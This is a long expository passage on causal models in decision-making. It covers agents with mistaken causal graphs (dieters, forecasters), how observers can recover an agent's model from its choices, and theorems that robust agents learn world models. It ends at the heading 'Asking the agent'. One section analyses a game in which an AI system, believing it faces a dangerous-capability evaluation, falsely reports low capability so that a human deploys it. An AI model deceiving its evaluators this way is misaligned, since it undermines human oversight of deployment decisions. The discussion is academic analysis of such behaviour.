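Suppose a third doctor gives the reversed graph probability r and considers having the clerk type "negative" on every report. The gain is 9.3 points if the reversed graph is right and −10.6 if it is wrong, so accepting looks worthwhile if

$$9.3r-10.6(1-r)>0$$

This holds when r is above about 0.53. The doctor's choice of treatment doesn't depend on r as long as the laboratory writes the reports, because both graphs lead to the same policy.

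Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues add one axiom to Savage's, which equates choosing an action with intervening on a variable in the true causal model. Their theory combines the subjective and objective readings. The agent's probabilities for the graphs are subjective, but the axiom assumes that one true model exists.

This theorem supports fewer conclusions about the agent's causal beliefs than the other two do. The formula uses only the averaged probabilities of outcomes, and a single graph with an arrow from the action to the outcome can reproduce any such average. An agent that weighs ten graphs can therefore have exactly the same preferences among the available actions as an agent that is certain of one. The formula is more useful as advice to an agent that already has probabilities for several graphs, and Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues interpret the theorem normatively.

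### Agents who hold different graphs

When several agents interact, each one's best action can depend on which diagram the others believe is correct. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore drop the usual assumption that all agents share the same correct diagram.

In their example, a human evaluates an AI system and decides whether to deploy it. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system knows its capability and reports it as high or low, truthfully or not. It gets a utility of 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human gets 0 for not deploying. The human is testing for honesty, but the system believes that this is a test for dangerous capabilities:

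| | True situation | What the AI system believes |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | Capability and report | Report only |
| Human's utility from deploying | 1 if the report is honest, −5 if not | 1 if capability is low, −5 if high |

In the true situation, the human does best by deploying the system only if its report is honest. The system's best response is to be honest, which would get it deployed every time.

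In the situation the system believes in, an honest system would be deployed only when its capability is low, for an average utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it always reports "low", the human learns nothing from the report, and deploying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 to the human, compared with 0 for not deploying. The system therefore expects to be deployed every time if it always reports "low", so it does. In reality, when its capability is high, the human sees the lie and refuses to deploy it. On average the system gets 0.8 and the human gets 0.9, whereas each would get 1 if the system were honest. These two policies aren't an equilibrium in either diagram alone.

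Foxabbott and colleagues represent the beliefs as a tree of diagrams with the true diagram at the root. Below it are the diagrams that the human and the system believe in, then the diagrams that each thinks each agent believes in, and so on without end. Two objects are enough to define the whole tree. The first consists of the true diagram and the agents' beliefs, where the human is certain of the first object and the system is certain of the second. The second consists of the mistaken diagram and beliefs in which both agents are certain of the second object. The overall structure isn't a graphical model, so tests such as d-separation apply only within each diagram.

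Most work on games with incomplete information, including Ya'akov Gal and Avi Pfeffer's on networks of influence diagrams (2008), assumes a common prior: the agents start with the same probability distribution over possible situations and differ only because they have received different information. No common prior fits the example. The prior probability of each situation must equal the average probability that the system gives it. The system always gives the true situation probability 0, so that situation's prior probability would also have to be 0, and the human couldn't be certain of it.

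The main theorem is that these trees are equivalent to a corresponding kind of extensive-form game, in which each possible situation is a game tree instead of a diagram. Policies in one form translate into strategies in the other without changing any agent's expected utility under its own beliefs. The theorem takes the agents' beliefs as given, so it doesn't explain how they came to disagree.

A Nash equilibrium therefore exists if the agents remember their earlier observations and actions and there are finitely many situations and values. In such an equilibrium, each agent does the best it can by its own beliefs, given the others' policies. But a policy also specifies what an agent would do in situations that it considers impossible, and the equilibrium condition doesn't restrict those choices. In the example, the human is certain of the true diagram, so the human expects to lose nothing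 from a policy of deploying at random in the mistaken one. If the human did so, every way of reporting would be equally good for the system, including always reporting "low". These policies form an equilibrium, but the system has no reason to expect a human who believes the mistaken diagram to act at random when deploying is worth 0.4 more than refusing.

Foxabbott and colleagues exclude such equilibria by cutting the tree off at a finite depth. At the bottom, an agent takes the policies of all the others as given and solves an ordinary decision problem. Its solution becomes a fixed policy one level up, and so on to the root. In the example, they suppose the system thinks the human expects honest reports. A human who believed the mistaken diagram and expected honesty would deploy after a report of "low" and refuse after "high", so the system always reports "low". The real human anticipates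 this and deploys only when the report is true.

The finite version can't represent the system's original belief that the mistaken diagram is common knowledge, because that belief has infinitely many levels. It also assumes that agents never face a choice in circumstances they had considered impossible. And it has to assume the policy at the bottom level, which rational choice doesn't explain. If the system instead thought that the human expected it to always lie, it would expect the human to refuse after "low" and deploy after "high". It would then always report "high", and the real human would deploy it only in the 10% of cases where that report was true.

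## What happens when the agent's causal model is wrong?

A wrong causal graph doesn't always lead to wrong decisions. The doctor who believed that positive test results cause infections still treated the right patients, and made a bad decision only when the clerk offered to change the reports. Other wrong graphs lead to bad decisions in ordinary situations, even if the agent has unlimited accurate data.

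The economist Ran Spiegler models agents with such graphs in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2014; later journal version 2016). The variables include the agent's action a, a signal t that it observes before acting, and outcomes y. The true distribution p gives the long-run frequency of each combination of values, including how often people in the agent's position choose each action. The agent also has a subjective diagram R. It learns from the data how each variable depends on its parents in R, then multiplies these conditional probabilities together to get its subjective distribution $p_R$. Each conditional probability is accurate, but the product can be wrong because R may leave out dependences in p. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility under $p_R(y\mid t,a)$.

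### The dieter's dilemma

*Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) illustrates this with people deciding whether to take a dietary supplement. A person is in good health with probability 0.5, whether or not they take the supplement. A blood marker is normal if the person is healthy or takes the supplement, and abnormal otherwise. The true graph is supplement → marker ← health, but people believe it is supplement → marker → health.

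Suppose that 250 out of 1,000 people take the supplement:

| | Normal marker | Abnormal marker |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 500 | 0 |
| Unhealthy, takes the supplement | 125 | 0 |
| Unhealthy, doesn't take it | 0 | 375 |

Of the 625 people with a normal marker, 500 (80%) are healthy. Nobody with an abnormal marker is healthy. The supplement guarantees a normal marker, while half of those who don't take it have one. Someone who thinks the marker causes health therefore expects an 80% chance of being healthy with the supplement and a 40% chance without it. In reality the chance is 50% either way. Health is exogenous to the decision, but it is a descendant of the supplement in the graph people believe, so they treat it as an outcome of taking the supplement.

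If a share s of people take the supplement, a person with a normal marker is healthy with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5s), or 1/(1 + s). The believed gain from taking it is

$$\frac{1}{1+s}-\frac{0.5}{1+s}=\frac{0.5}{1+s}$$

This falls as more people take the supplement, because more unhealthy people then have normal markers, which makes a normal marker weaker evidence of health.

Suppose that good health is worth 1 and the supplement costs 0.4. The believed gain would be 0.5 if nobody took it, so everyone would want it, and 0.25 if everyone took it, so everyone would want to stop. When a quarter of people take it (s = 0.25), the believed gain is 0.4, so people are indifferent and that share can continue taking it indefinitely. The average person loses 0.1, because a quarter of the population spends 0.4 on a supplement that doesn't improve their health.

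Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium, meaning that people choose only actions that look best according to beliefs formed from data their own choices helped to produce. An agent with the correct graph doesn't need this idea, because the true effect of the supplement is the same however many people take it. The formal definition assumes that people occasionally choose each action by mistake, and lets the frequency of these mistakes shrink to zero. Without the mistakes, people couldn't learn from the data what the supplement does to the marker if nobody chose to take it. A personal equilibrium always exists, but it may require people to randomise or to act differently from one another, as it does here.

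Comparing the health of people who do and don't take the supplement would reveal the error. Spiegler suggests that people may not have the data, or may not think to look for a correlation that isn't in their model. For example, one set of records might cover the supplement and the marker, and another the marker and health, while none covers both the supplement and health. Someone who filled in each missing health value by drawing at random from the values recorded for people with the same marker would arrive at exactly the beliefs in the example.

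### When a wrong graph does no harm

A graph with all the true arrows and some unnecessary ones leads to correct beliefs, because the agent will learn from the data that the extra arrows have no effect. An agent whose graph links every pair of variables is also safe, whichever way the arrows point. If the dieters added an arrow directly from the supplement to health, they would check how health varies with the supplement for each state of the marker. They would then find no overall effect, even though their graph would still reverse the arrow between marker and health.

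Reversed arrows are also harmless if the two graphs are equivalent, meaning that they always produce the same beliefs from the same data. Graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders with unlinked parents. The two doctors' graphs are equivalent, so they differ only about interventions such as the clerk's. The dieters' graph isn't equivalent to the true one, because the marker is a collider in the true graph and the middle of a chain in theirs.

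An agent has a weaker form of protection if its errors cancel out on average. In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?*, Spiegler calls a graph perfect if it links any two variables that cause the same third variable. He proves that an agent's average estimates are correct for every true distribution if and only if its graph is perfect. If the variables are jointly normal, the average estimates are correct for any graph.

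The dieters' graph is perfect because no variable in it has two causes. A quarter of the dieters expect an 80% chance of good health and the rest expect 40%. These expectations average to the true 50%, but the dieters still waste money on the supplement.

Unbiased averages matter more in Spiegler's example of monetary policy, in which output rises only when inflation is higher than businesses expected. Suppose businesses believe that the central bank's policy and output both cause inflation but have no link to each other. This graph is not perfect, and in some circumstances the central bank can keep inflation above the average forecast and so raise average output. If businesses instead believed that policy affects inflation and inflation affects output, their forecasts would be right on average and the bank couldn't do this.

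Spiegler's 2014 paper also identifies when the believed effect of an action doesn't depend on how often people choose it. For an agent with no signal, each variable that the agent thinks its action doesn't directly affect must really be independent of the action once the variable's supposed parents are known. The dieters' graph fails this test because, among people with a normal marker, those who take the supplement are less likely to be healthy.

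Beliefs that pass the test are stable, but they can still be wrong. Suppose a seller's valuation of an object is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the object is worth 10 more to the buyer. The seller accepts any bid at or above their own valuation. A buyer who understands that acceptance signals a lower value should bid 10, for an average profit of 0.5, counting rejected bids as zero. A buyer who ignores this link thinks the object is worth 60 on average whatever the seller accepts, so they bid 30 and expect an average profit of 9. But a seller who accepts 30 values the object at 15 on average, so it is worth only 25 to the buyer, and the buyer's average profit is actually −1.5.

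Adding a few missing arrows doesn't reliably improve an agent's choices either. Spiegler compares graphs in cases where the action affects none of the other variables. If two graphs are not equivalent and each leaves some pair of variables unlinked, neither one always leads to the better choice when the two lead to different choices.

### Reversed causes in forecasting and policy

Governments can make the dieters' mistake too. In another of Spiegler's examples, a government chooses between austerity and extra spending. Growth is high or low with equal probability whatever the government chooses, and public debt is high only if the government spends more and growth is low. The government should spend more, because spending has benefits and doesn't affect growth, but it believes that debt reduces growth. If it values high growth more than twice as much as the benefits of spending, it will choose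 austerity at least some of the time. If it values high growth at least four times as much, always choosing austerity is an equilibrium.

Spiegler (2021), in *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, studies a similar error with continuous variables. The agent observes θ, chooses a, and wants a to be as close as possible to an outcome x. A further variable y depends on both:

$$x=\theta-\gamma a+\varepsilon,\qquad y=x-\lambda a+\eta$$

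The noise terms ε and η are independent and normal, and γ and λ lie between 0 and 1. The agent thinks that y is a cause of x and that neither θ nor a affects y. Its best action according to the true graph and the action it actually chooses are

$$a_{\text{true}}=\frac{\theta}{1+\gamma},\qquad a_{\text{believed}}=\frac{\theta}{1+\gamma+\tau(1-\lambda)}$$

where τ is the variance of ε divided by the variance of η. An agent with the correct graph could ignore these variances and y itself.

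For example, suppose the action is a business's forecast of inflation, θ is money growth, x is inflation and y is employment. The forecast doesn't affect inflation, so γ = 0. Suppose also that it doesn't affect employment, so λ = 0, and that the two variances are equal, so τ = 1. Businesses use the data to predict inflation from money growth and employment, and find that the best prediction gives each a weight of one half. They then average over employment as if it were unrelated to money growth, so their forecasts include only half of money growth's effect. When money growth implies that inflation will be 4 points above its mean, they forecast only 2 points above.

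If only surprise inflation affects employment, λ = 1 and businesses correctly forecast inflation of 4. In the data, for a given level of money growth and employment, inflation is higher when the forecast was higher. Businesses mistake this for an effect of their forecasts on inflation, and this apparent effect makes up for the half they lost.

Spiegler concludes that a decision can protect an "actor", whose choices affect the data, from an error that would mislead a "spectator", whose choices don't, but the protection is complete only if λ = 1. He presents the economic stories as illustrations and takes no position on which way causation runs in reality.

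### Controlling for the wrong variables

People often try to isolate the effect of an action by comparing cases that are similar in other ways. In *Behavioral Causal Inference*, Spiegler (2023) asks how much people can lose if they hold the wrong variables fixed. In his main model, the action has no effect on the outcome, and people lose c, which is between 0 and 1, if they don't choose the action they would otherwise prefer.

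If the agent controls for too few variables, a common cause of the action and the outcome can bias its estimate, but controlling for too many can create a false effect. In the graph a ← x₁ → x₂ ← x₃ → y, the action a and the outcome y are independent, so comparing outcomes across actions correctly shows no effect. Controlling for the collider x₂ makes a and y dependent.

These errors can arise only when people behave differently in different circumstances, which limits the damage. Suppose the action varies only because of a common cause x, and everyone would prefer not to act if acting had no effect. Only people who can see x can vary their action with it. But these people also hold x fixed when they study the data, so they learn that the action has no effect and never choose it. The correlation that could have misled everyone else then disappears.

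This argument can fail if different people control for different variables. Suppose that half of all people are young and, independently, half are fit, and that only those who are both young and fit stay well over the winter. A vitamin has no effect. Half of the population has records by age and the other half has records by fitness. In one equilibrium, people with age records take the vitamin if they are young, and people with fitness records take it if they are fit. Of 400 young people, the records would show:

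| | Stayed well | Fell ill |
|---|---|---|
| Took the vitamin | 200 | 100 |
| Didn't take it | 0 | 100 |

The 200 fit people all take the vitamin, and so do the 100 unfit people with age records. To a young person who can't see fitness in the records, the vitamin seems to raise the chance of staying well by 67 percentage points, so it looks worth taking if c is below 0.67. Fit people with fitness records make the same mistake about age, so half the population takes a useless vitamin.

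If the people with fitness records could also see age, they would find that the vitamin makes no difference among people of the same age and fitness, and they would stop taking it. Taking the vitamin would then no longer be a sign of fitness among young people, so the people with only age records would stop too.

Spiegler's general result depends on whether one can rank the groups in this way. For any two groups, at least one must control for everything the other uses to choose its action, and the ranking must be consistent across three or more groups. If everyone has the same preferences, the largest possible average loss is zero when the groups can be ranked and c when they can't. The average loss in the vitamin example is c/2, but it approaches c if almost everyone is young and fit.

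The protection is weaker when preferences differ, because nobody has the data to control for other people's preferences. Spiegler has partial results for people who know the current value of every variable in their records. If the outcome depends only on preferences and one group in every pair controls for everything the other uses, the probability of a wrong choice is at most the product of the shares of people with each preference, which is a quarter with an even split. If there is a pair in which neither group does this, the bound is at least the larger of the two shares, which is one half with an even split. The average loss is c times the probability of a wrong choice.

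### Can an agent correct its model by acting?

The agents in these examples never question their graphs. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, let an agent weigh several causal models and revise its beliefs after each action. An action sets some variables and lets the agent observe others. If the agent gave model M probability μ(M) and then observed o, its new probability is

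$$\mu'(M)=\frac{\mu(M)\,\pi(M,o)}{\sum_{M'}\mu(M')\,\pi(M',o)}$$

where π(M, o) is the probability that M would produce that observation after the action. If none of the models it believed in could have produced the observation, the agent switches to a fallback set of beliefs. It doesn't need to have foreseen this switch.

In the first example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the bounty to reduce the snake population from 1 to 0 on a simple scale. Instead it rises to 2, because people breed snakes for the money and some escape. He can't explain this with his model, so he adopts one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

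Their second example is a tribe that performs a daily ritual before dawn, believing that the sun wouldn't rise without it. The sun always rises, as their model predicts. They could discover their mistake only by skipping the ritual, but they are certain that skipping it would be disastrous and teach them nothing. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, meaning that the agent's action is the best one according to its beliefs and the results never change those beliefs. The dieters, unlike the tribe, wouldn't need a new experiment to discover their mistake. Most of them don't take the supplement, so recording who took it and who was healthy would be enough.

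If there is no randomness and the agent's initial or fallback beliefs cover the true model, the agent must end up in a steady state, because each change of mind rules out at least one of finitely many models. But that steady state can be false, like the tribe's.

When outcomes are random, the agent may never settle on one action. Suppose it can press a left or a right button, and each pays off half of the time. The agent is sure that one button pays off 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. If it keeps pressing right, it becomes convinced that right is the 50% button and switches to left. The same then happens with left, so it keeps switching forever. It never rules out either of its models, because each result is possible under both.

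One remedy is for the agent to consider that all its models may be wrong. Halpern and colleagues have the agent estimate how likely each action is to produce a result it can't explain, and assign a value to such a discovery. The agent may then try an action it would reject based on its current models alone, particularly if the alternatives look poor. The tribe would skip the ritual only if they thought a surprise was likely and valuable enough to risk losing the sun. The theory doesn't explain how an agent should choose these two numbers.

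### How well do people use causal graphs?

Spiegler's agents always calculate correctly with their graphs. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, review how real people reason. They note that economists so far have little evidence on how people act when their causal model is wrong. Most of the experiments they describe in detail test whether people reason correctly with a graph the experimenter gives them.

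People usually adjust their judgements in the right direction, but by too little. For example, when they learn that one cause of an event was present, they tend to think another cause less likely. This is correct for a collider, but they lower their estimate by less than the probabilities imply. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen, people earned more for choosing the causal model that fitted some data. About two thirds consistently chose correctly when they had to recognise that fixing the middle variable in a chain blocks the first variable's influence on the last.

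People do worse when they reason within a graph described to them. In a 2014 experiment by Bob Rehder, participants thought the last variable in a chain was more likely to occur if the first had, even though they knew the value of the middle one. Some of these mistakes may come from using a richer graph than the experimenter intended. In a study by Park and Sloman, participants judged how likely one effect of a common cause was, and then learned that another effect was absent. Their average estimate fell from 75.8 to 66.5 when the two effects came about in the same way, as when strong sunlight leads people to wear both sunglasses and long sleeves. It fell only from 75.1 to 72.0 when the effects came about in different ways, as when people wear the long sleeves to protect against malaria. In the first case, participants may have taken the missing sunglasses as a sign that the sunlight wasn't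 strong, although the experimenters' graph had no separate node for sunlight.

Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, tested whether causal diagrams help people choose what to do. Forty-seven people with no experience of trimming horses' hooves each worked through five hoof problems, such as an infected crack, and saw a different amount of causal information for each problem. They rated six interventions per problem and chose the best. One intervention treated only the symptom, for example by disinfecting the crack. Two corrected a nearby cause, such as an overgrown hoof wall, and one corrected a cause further back in the chain. The other two were useless or harmful.

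| Information about each intervention | Chose to treat the symptom | Chose a nearby cause | Chose a distant cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and location only | 53% | 32% | 4% |
| Whether it helps or harms | 38% | 60% | 2% |
| Main mechanism | 47% | 43% | 11% |
| Detailed mechanism | 47% | 34% | 19% |
| Detailed mechanism within a larger diagram | 47% | 30% | 23% |

Müller had expected the detailed diagrams to turn people away from treating symptoms. Instead, they mainly led people to choose distant causes over nearby ones. Treating the symptom remained the most popular single option throughout, although the diagrams showed that it left the underlying problem in place. The percentages in each row come from only 47 choices, and Müller does not test the differences statistically.

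Information much simpler than the largest diagram also raised the ratings substantially. On a scale from −5 to 5, the average rating for treating a distant cause rose from −0.4 to 3.4 once participants knew that the treatment would help. With the largest diagram, the average was 3.3.

Treating the symptom may have been reasonable. The participants knew that the hoof was infected, but the diagrams described causes in general and didn't confirm that this horse had any particular one, such as an overgrown hoof wall. An infected hoof may also need disinfecting regardless of the cause. However, some participants said afterwards that they had chosen the intervention with only one step because it seemed the most direct, and others said they had mainly checked whether the diagram marked an intervention as helpful or harmful.

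## Can an observer recover the agent's causal model?

The clinic's two doctors disagree about the direction of the arrow between infection and test result, but they treat the same patients, so an observer couldn't tell which doctor believes which graph by watching the clinic on an ordinary day. The observer would have to create situations in which the two graphs lead to different choices.

The theorems of Schenone and of Halpern and Piermont recover the agent's causal model from its preferences about interventions, many of which are hypothetical. An observer can also try to recover the model from the agent's actual choices.

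### Changing the data

In *Subjective Causality in Choice*, Ellis and Thysen (2022) have the observer change the data that the agent learns from. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. Patients can also have tangles, a different kind of deposit. The doctor has records of 80 patients, about half of whom took the drug. Almost none of the patients who took it have plaques, while almost all of the others do.

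| | Healthy | Diseased | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plaque, no tangles | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Plaque, no tangles | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| No plaque, tangles | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Plaque, tangles | 9 | 21 | 30% |

Overall, 50% of patients without plaque are healthy, compared with 40% of those with plaque. But among patients with tangles, and also among patients without them, the share who are healthy is 10 percentage points higher for those with plaque.

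Suppose the doctor thinks the drug affects tangles as well as plaque. Of the patients without plaque, 25% have tangles, compared with 75% of those with plaque, and she counts this difference as an effect of the drug. She expects 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of patients to be healthy with the drug and 40% without it, so she prescribes it.

Now suppose she thinks the tangles came first and influenced who got the drug. The drug can't change them, so she assumes that half her patients have tangles whether or not they take it, the same share as in the full records. She then expects 40% of patients to be healthy with the drug and 50% without it, so she doesn't prescribe it. An observer can therefore tell from her choice which of the two graphs she believes.

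This doctor combines her graph with the data the way Spiegler's agents do. The observer records how often she chooses each treatment for each dataset, and assumes her most frequent choice is the one that looks best to her.

The observer can test which causal chains she believes in by showing her data in which plaque is independent of everything else. If she chooses every treatment equally often, whatever the other correlations in the data, then every chain she believes leads from treatment to health must pass through plaque. If she favours one treatment for any such dataset, she believes in at least one chain that does not include plaque.

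Finding the order of the variables in a chain takes a different dataset. Suppose the observer knows that the doctor believes in a single chain from the drug to health, through both plaque and tangles, but not which comes first. These 400 patients would settle it:

| | Healthy | Diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, no plaque | 100 without tangles | 100 with tangles |
| No drug, plaque | 100 without tangles | 100 without tangles |

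If she thinks that tangles affect plaque and plaque affects health, she is indifferent to the drug, because half of the patients are healthy with or without plaque. If she thinks that plaque affects tangles and tangles affect health, she notices that two thirds of the patients without tangles are healthy and none with tangles are. The drug seems to give half of the patients tangles, so she expects one third to be healthy with the drug and two thirds without it.

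The observer can also find the confounders she adjusts for, which are variables she thinks influenced both past treatment choices and something else on the way to health. Suppose the treatment is independent of every variable except one, and that variable isn't on any of her chains from treatment to health. If she still prefers one treatment, she must be adjusting for that variable.

Ellis and Thysen prove that the only parts of the graph an agent's choices reveal are the outcome she cares about, her confounders, and the shortest chains to the outcome from her action and from each confounder. For example, a doctor who thinks that plaque harms health partly by causing tangles makes the same choices as one who thinks that it harms health directly. Both use the overall relationship between plaque and health, which already includes any effect through tangles. Choices also can't reveal what a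 doctor thinks the disease itself causes.

Knowing an agent's causal model can help predict how the agent will react to a new policy. A firm that hires few minority workers may dislike employing them, or it may believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are less productive because they have less education. Scholarships for minority students could change the firm's behaviour in the second case but not in the first.

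The observer has to know a lot in advance, including which variables the agent considers and exactly what data she uses. The observer also has to see her choose many times with each dataset, since the method depends on telling indifference from a slight preference. Without confounders, a finite number of datasets is enough, but some of them have to contain very unusual correlations. Ellis and Thysen assume she never changes her graph in response to the data, however strange. They also assume the graph is perfect in Spiegler's sense, though they say similar methods work for other graphs.

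Choices are harder to interpret when they also produce the data, as in Spiegler's personal equilibrium. Suppose a doctor thinks that treatments affect health only through plaque. There are three treatments, and half of the patients recover with each:

- treatment A leaves every patient with plaque;
- treatment B leaves plaque only in those who recover;
- treatment C leaves plaque only in those who don't recover.

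If only A and B are available, everyone without plaque is ill, so plaque looks good for health and the doctor prefers A. With the payoffs in Ellis and Thysen's example, she chooses B about 16% of the time. If C is also available, she can choose each treatment a third of the time, because plaque and health are then unrelated in her data. Adding C can therefore roughly double how often she chooses B, which can't happen in standard models of random choice. Ellis and Thysen show that their theory is still testable, because it allows such anomalies only when the doctor draws different causal conclusions from the two sets of data.

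### Changing the world

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers changes to the world instead. Its theorem is about agents that still choose well after each change.

It covers causal influence diagrams with one decision and one utility node, in which every variable has finitely many values and no common causes are missing. The decision can affect the utility directly but not through other variables. The best policy must also depend on how the rest of the world behaves, because otherwise the agent could ignore every change. The medical diagram satisfies these conditions, since the treatment affects only the health score and the best treatment depends on how common the infection is.

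The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone. For example, an intervention could make every patient healthy, or swap positive and negative test results. The observer can define such interventions without knowing the graph. The observer can also hide some of the agent's signals, which Richens and Everitt call masking, and choose between interventions at random.

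The agent knows which mixture of interventions σ is in force, and responds with a policy $\pi_\sigma$. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected utility under σ and what it achieves. The theorem assumes that this is at most δ for every mixture of local interventions on the environment, including those with masking:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta$$

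For almost all diagrams in this class, someone who knows the variables, the utility function and all the policies can then calculate an approximate causal model. For each ancestor of the utility, the calculated probabilities P′ satisfy

$$|P'(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)|\;\leq\;\gamma(\delta)$$

The error bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. If the agent has no regret, the observer can find the exact graph and joint distribution of these variables. If it has some regret, the observer may miss arrows for weak effects but won't add false ones.

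"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases. For example, a variable might change how much another varies without changing the expected utility of any action, so the best policy would not depend on it.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can calculate policies with low regret under all these interventions.

### Finding the doctor's switching points

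The proof looks for points at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose an observer knows the health scores, and so knows that treatment is the better choice when the chance of infection is above 0.4. The observer wants to find the infection rate g by watching a doctor who always makes the best choice. They hide the test results and tell the doctor that they leave each patient alone with probability q and otherwise infect them. The chance of infection is then 1 − q(1 − g), so the doctor switches when

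$$1-q(1-g)=0.4,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad g=1-\frac{0.6}{q}$$

When q is small, almost every patient is infected and the doctor treats them all. If the doctor stops treating when q reaches 0.857, the infection rate must be 30%. At the clinic with an infection rate of 10%, the doctor would stop when q reaches 0.667.

To find out how often the test detects an infection, the observer lets the doctor see the reports again. With probability q, they infect the patient and let the laboratory run the test. Otherwise they make the patient healthy and have the clerk type "positive". If the test detects a proportion s of infections, a patient with a positive report is infected with probability

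$$\frac{sq}{sq+(1-q)}$$

The doctor starts treating these patients when this passes 0.4. If the doctor starts at q = 0.426, then s = 0.9. An observer can find the false positive rate using a similar mixture.

To check the direction of the arrow, the observer has the clerk type "positive" on every report, hides the reports from the doctor, and measures the infection rate again. If the rate is still 0.3, the report doesn't affect the infection.

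For the doctor who believes the reversed graph, the same measurement would give 0.66, so the observer would recover that doctor's mistaken arrow. The theorem's regret bound excludes this doctor. Knowing that the clerk types "positive" on every report, the doctor would treat everyone and average 66 points, compared with 76 for treating no one. The method can therefore recover whatever causal model an agent consistently acts on, and low regret guarantees that this model is approximately true.

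An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late, because the two actions have similar expected utilities near the switching point. A doctor with a regret of up to 5 points could stop treating anywhere between q = 0.79 and q = 0.93, so the estimated infection rate could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.35. With a regret of up to 1 point, the estimate would be between 0.29 and 0.31.

In larger diagrams, the observer works backwards from the utility and finds one unknown probability at a time.

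### A test on simulated agents

Richens and Everitt tried a version of this method on 1,000 simulated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other, and a decision with two options. The direction of causation, the probabilities and the utilities were random. The method used only the utilities and the agent's choices under interventions. To simulate imperfect agents, Richens and Everitt had them choose at random whenever both options met the regret bound.

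The method found the right direction in about 90% of the environments, even when the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options before any intervention. Guessing would be right half the time.

This was an easy case, with only two possible graphs. The simulated agents also calculated their choices from the true model, so the experiment shows that the method can extract a model. It does not show that agents acquire one when they learn from experience.

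### Does the agent have the model?

Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent must have learned a causal model, in the sense that its policies contain the same information as one. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that the theorem doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents this model internally. For example, a doctor could follow a printed list of switching points without understanding where they came from. An observer could still calculate the infection rate and the test's accuracy from this doctor's choices.

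Researchers can examine a system's internal workings to find out whether it uses a model. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study by Li and colleagues of a neural network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, including for positions unlike any in its training data.

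The theorem implies that a doctor can't learn from ordinary records alone how to respond to every intervention on the reports, because those records can't settle the direction of the arrow between infection and test result. Any training method that reliably produced robust agents would need further data or assumptions to settle that direction.

Few real agents are likely to be this robust, because the agent must do well after interventions on every relevant variable, including those it never observes, without practice in the new conditions. A doctor in the ordinary clinic reveals much less. Treating only the patients who test positive shows that the chance of infection is above 0.4 after a positive test and below 0.4 after a negative one. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to reveal part of the causal model.

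The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose actions affect their utility through other variables, such as the program whose posts change users' opinions. Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended to such agents.

The observer must also know the agent's utility function in advance. According to Levine, behaviour can't reveal both a goal and a model without further assumptions. A switch at q = 0.857 implies an infection rate of 30% if the doctor's threshold for treatment is 0.4, but 42% if it is 0.5. In this small example, the observer could measure the threshold separately by infecting a known share of patients and making the rest healthy. But this requires complete control over infections and assumes that the doctor cares about nothing outside the diagram. Ellis and Thysen's observer can recover both the preferences and the graph because that observer knows the data behind the agent's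 probabilities.

In practice, an observer would also see individual actions, not exact policies. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments would then be enough to recover the model to a given accuracy.

### Changing the goal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result in which the agent's goal changes instead of its environment. As Levine summarizes it, if an agent can handle a large enough family of multi-step goals, an algorithm can use its policy to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. For goals that chain n sub-goals together, the error in these estimates is at most proportional to 1/√n, even if the agent usually fails.

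An observer can learn more from longer goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. If the robot can bet on whether the next push will succeed, betting on success shows only that it treats the chance as above one half. If it can bet on whether at least k of the next 100 pushes will succeed, it will switch from betting yes to betting no when k is around 70. The share of successes in n pushes typically varies by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so even a robot that notices only large differences in probability should switch when k/n is within roughly that distance of the true rate.

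This result doesn't require interventions on the environment. The observer sets the goals and so knows them, but needs the agent's policy for a very wide range of them. The result also gives the effects of the agent's own actions, while the 2024 theorem gives a causal graph of the environment.

An agent with a narrow task may need to know much less. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model of the environment from a model of the agent's interaction with it. The first predicts what the agent would observe after any sequence of actions. The second predicts only the actions and observations that occur when the agent follows its usual policy.

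Their example has a hidden variable that we can think of as a switch that is on or off. One action resets it at random and the other leaves it alone. After each action, the agent gets a reading that is correct, say, 80% of the time. If the agent leaves the switch alone, the evidence builds up, so the chance that the switch is on is 0.8 after one "on" reading, 0.94 after two, 0.985 after three, and so on. A full model of the environment must keep track of infinitely many such probabilities. But if the agent always resets the switch after at most three readings, only a few of them occur. A small model can then predict the whole interaction, even if it can't be used to work out the chance that the switch is on after ten readings in a row.

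This is compatible with both theorems, because they apply to agents that succeed in many more situations than one policy would produce. But it means an agent can contain an accurate predictive model without knowing what would happen if it acted differently.

### Asking the agent

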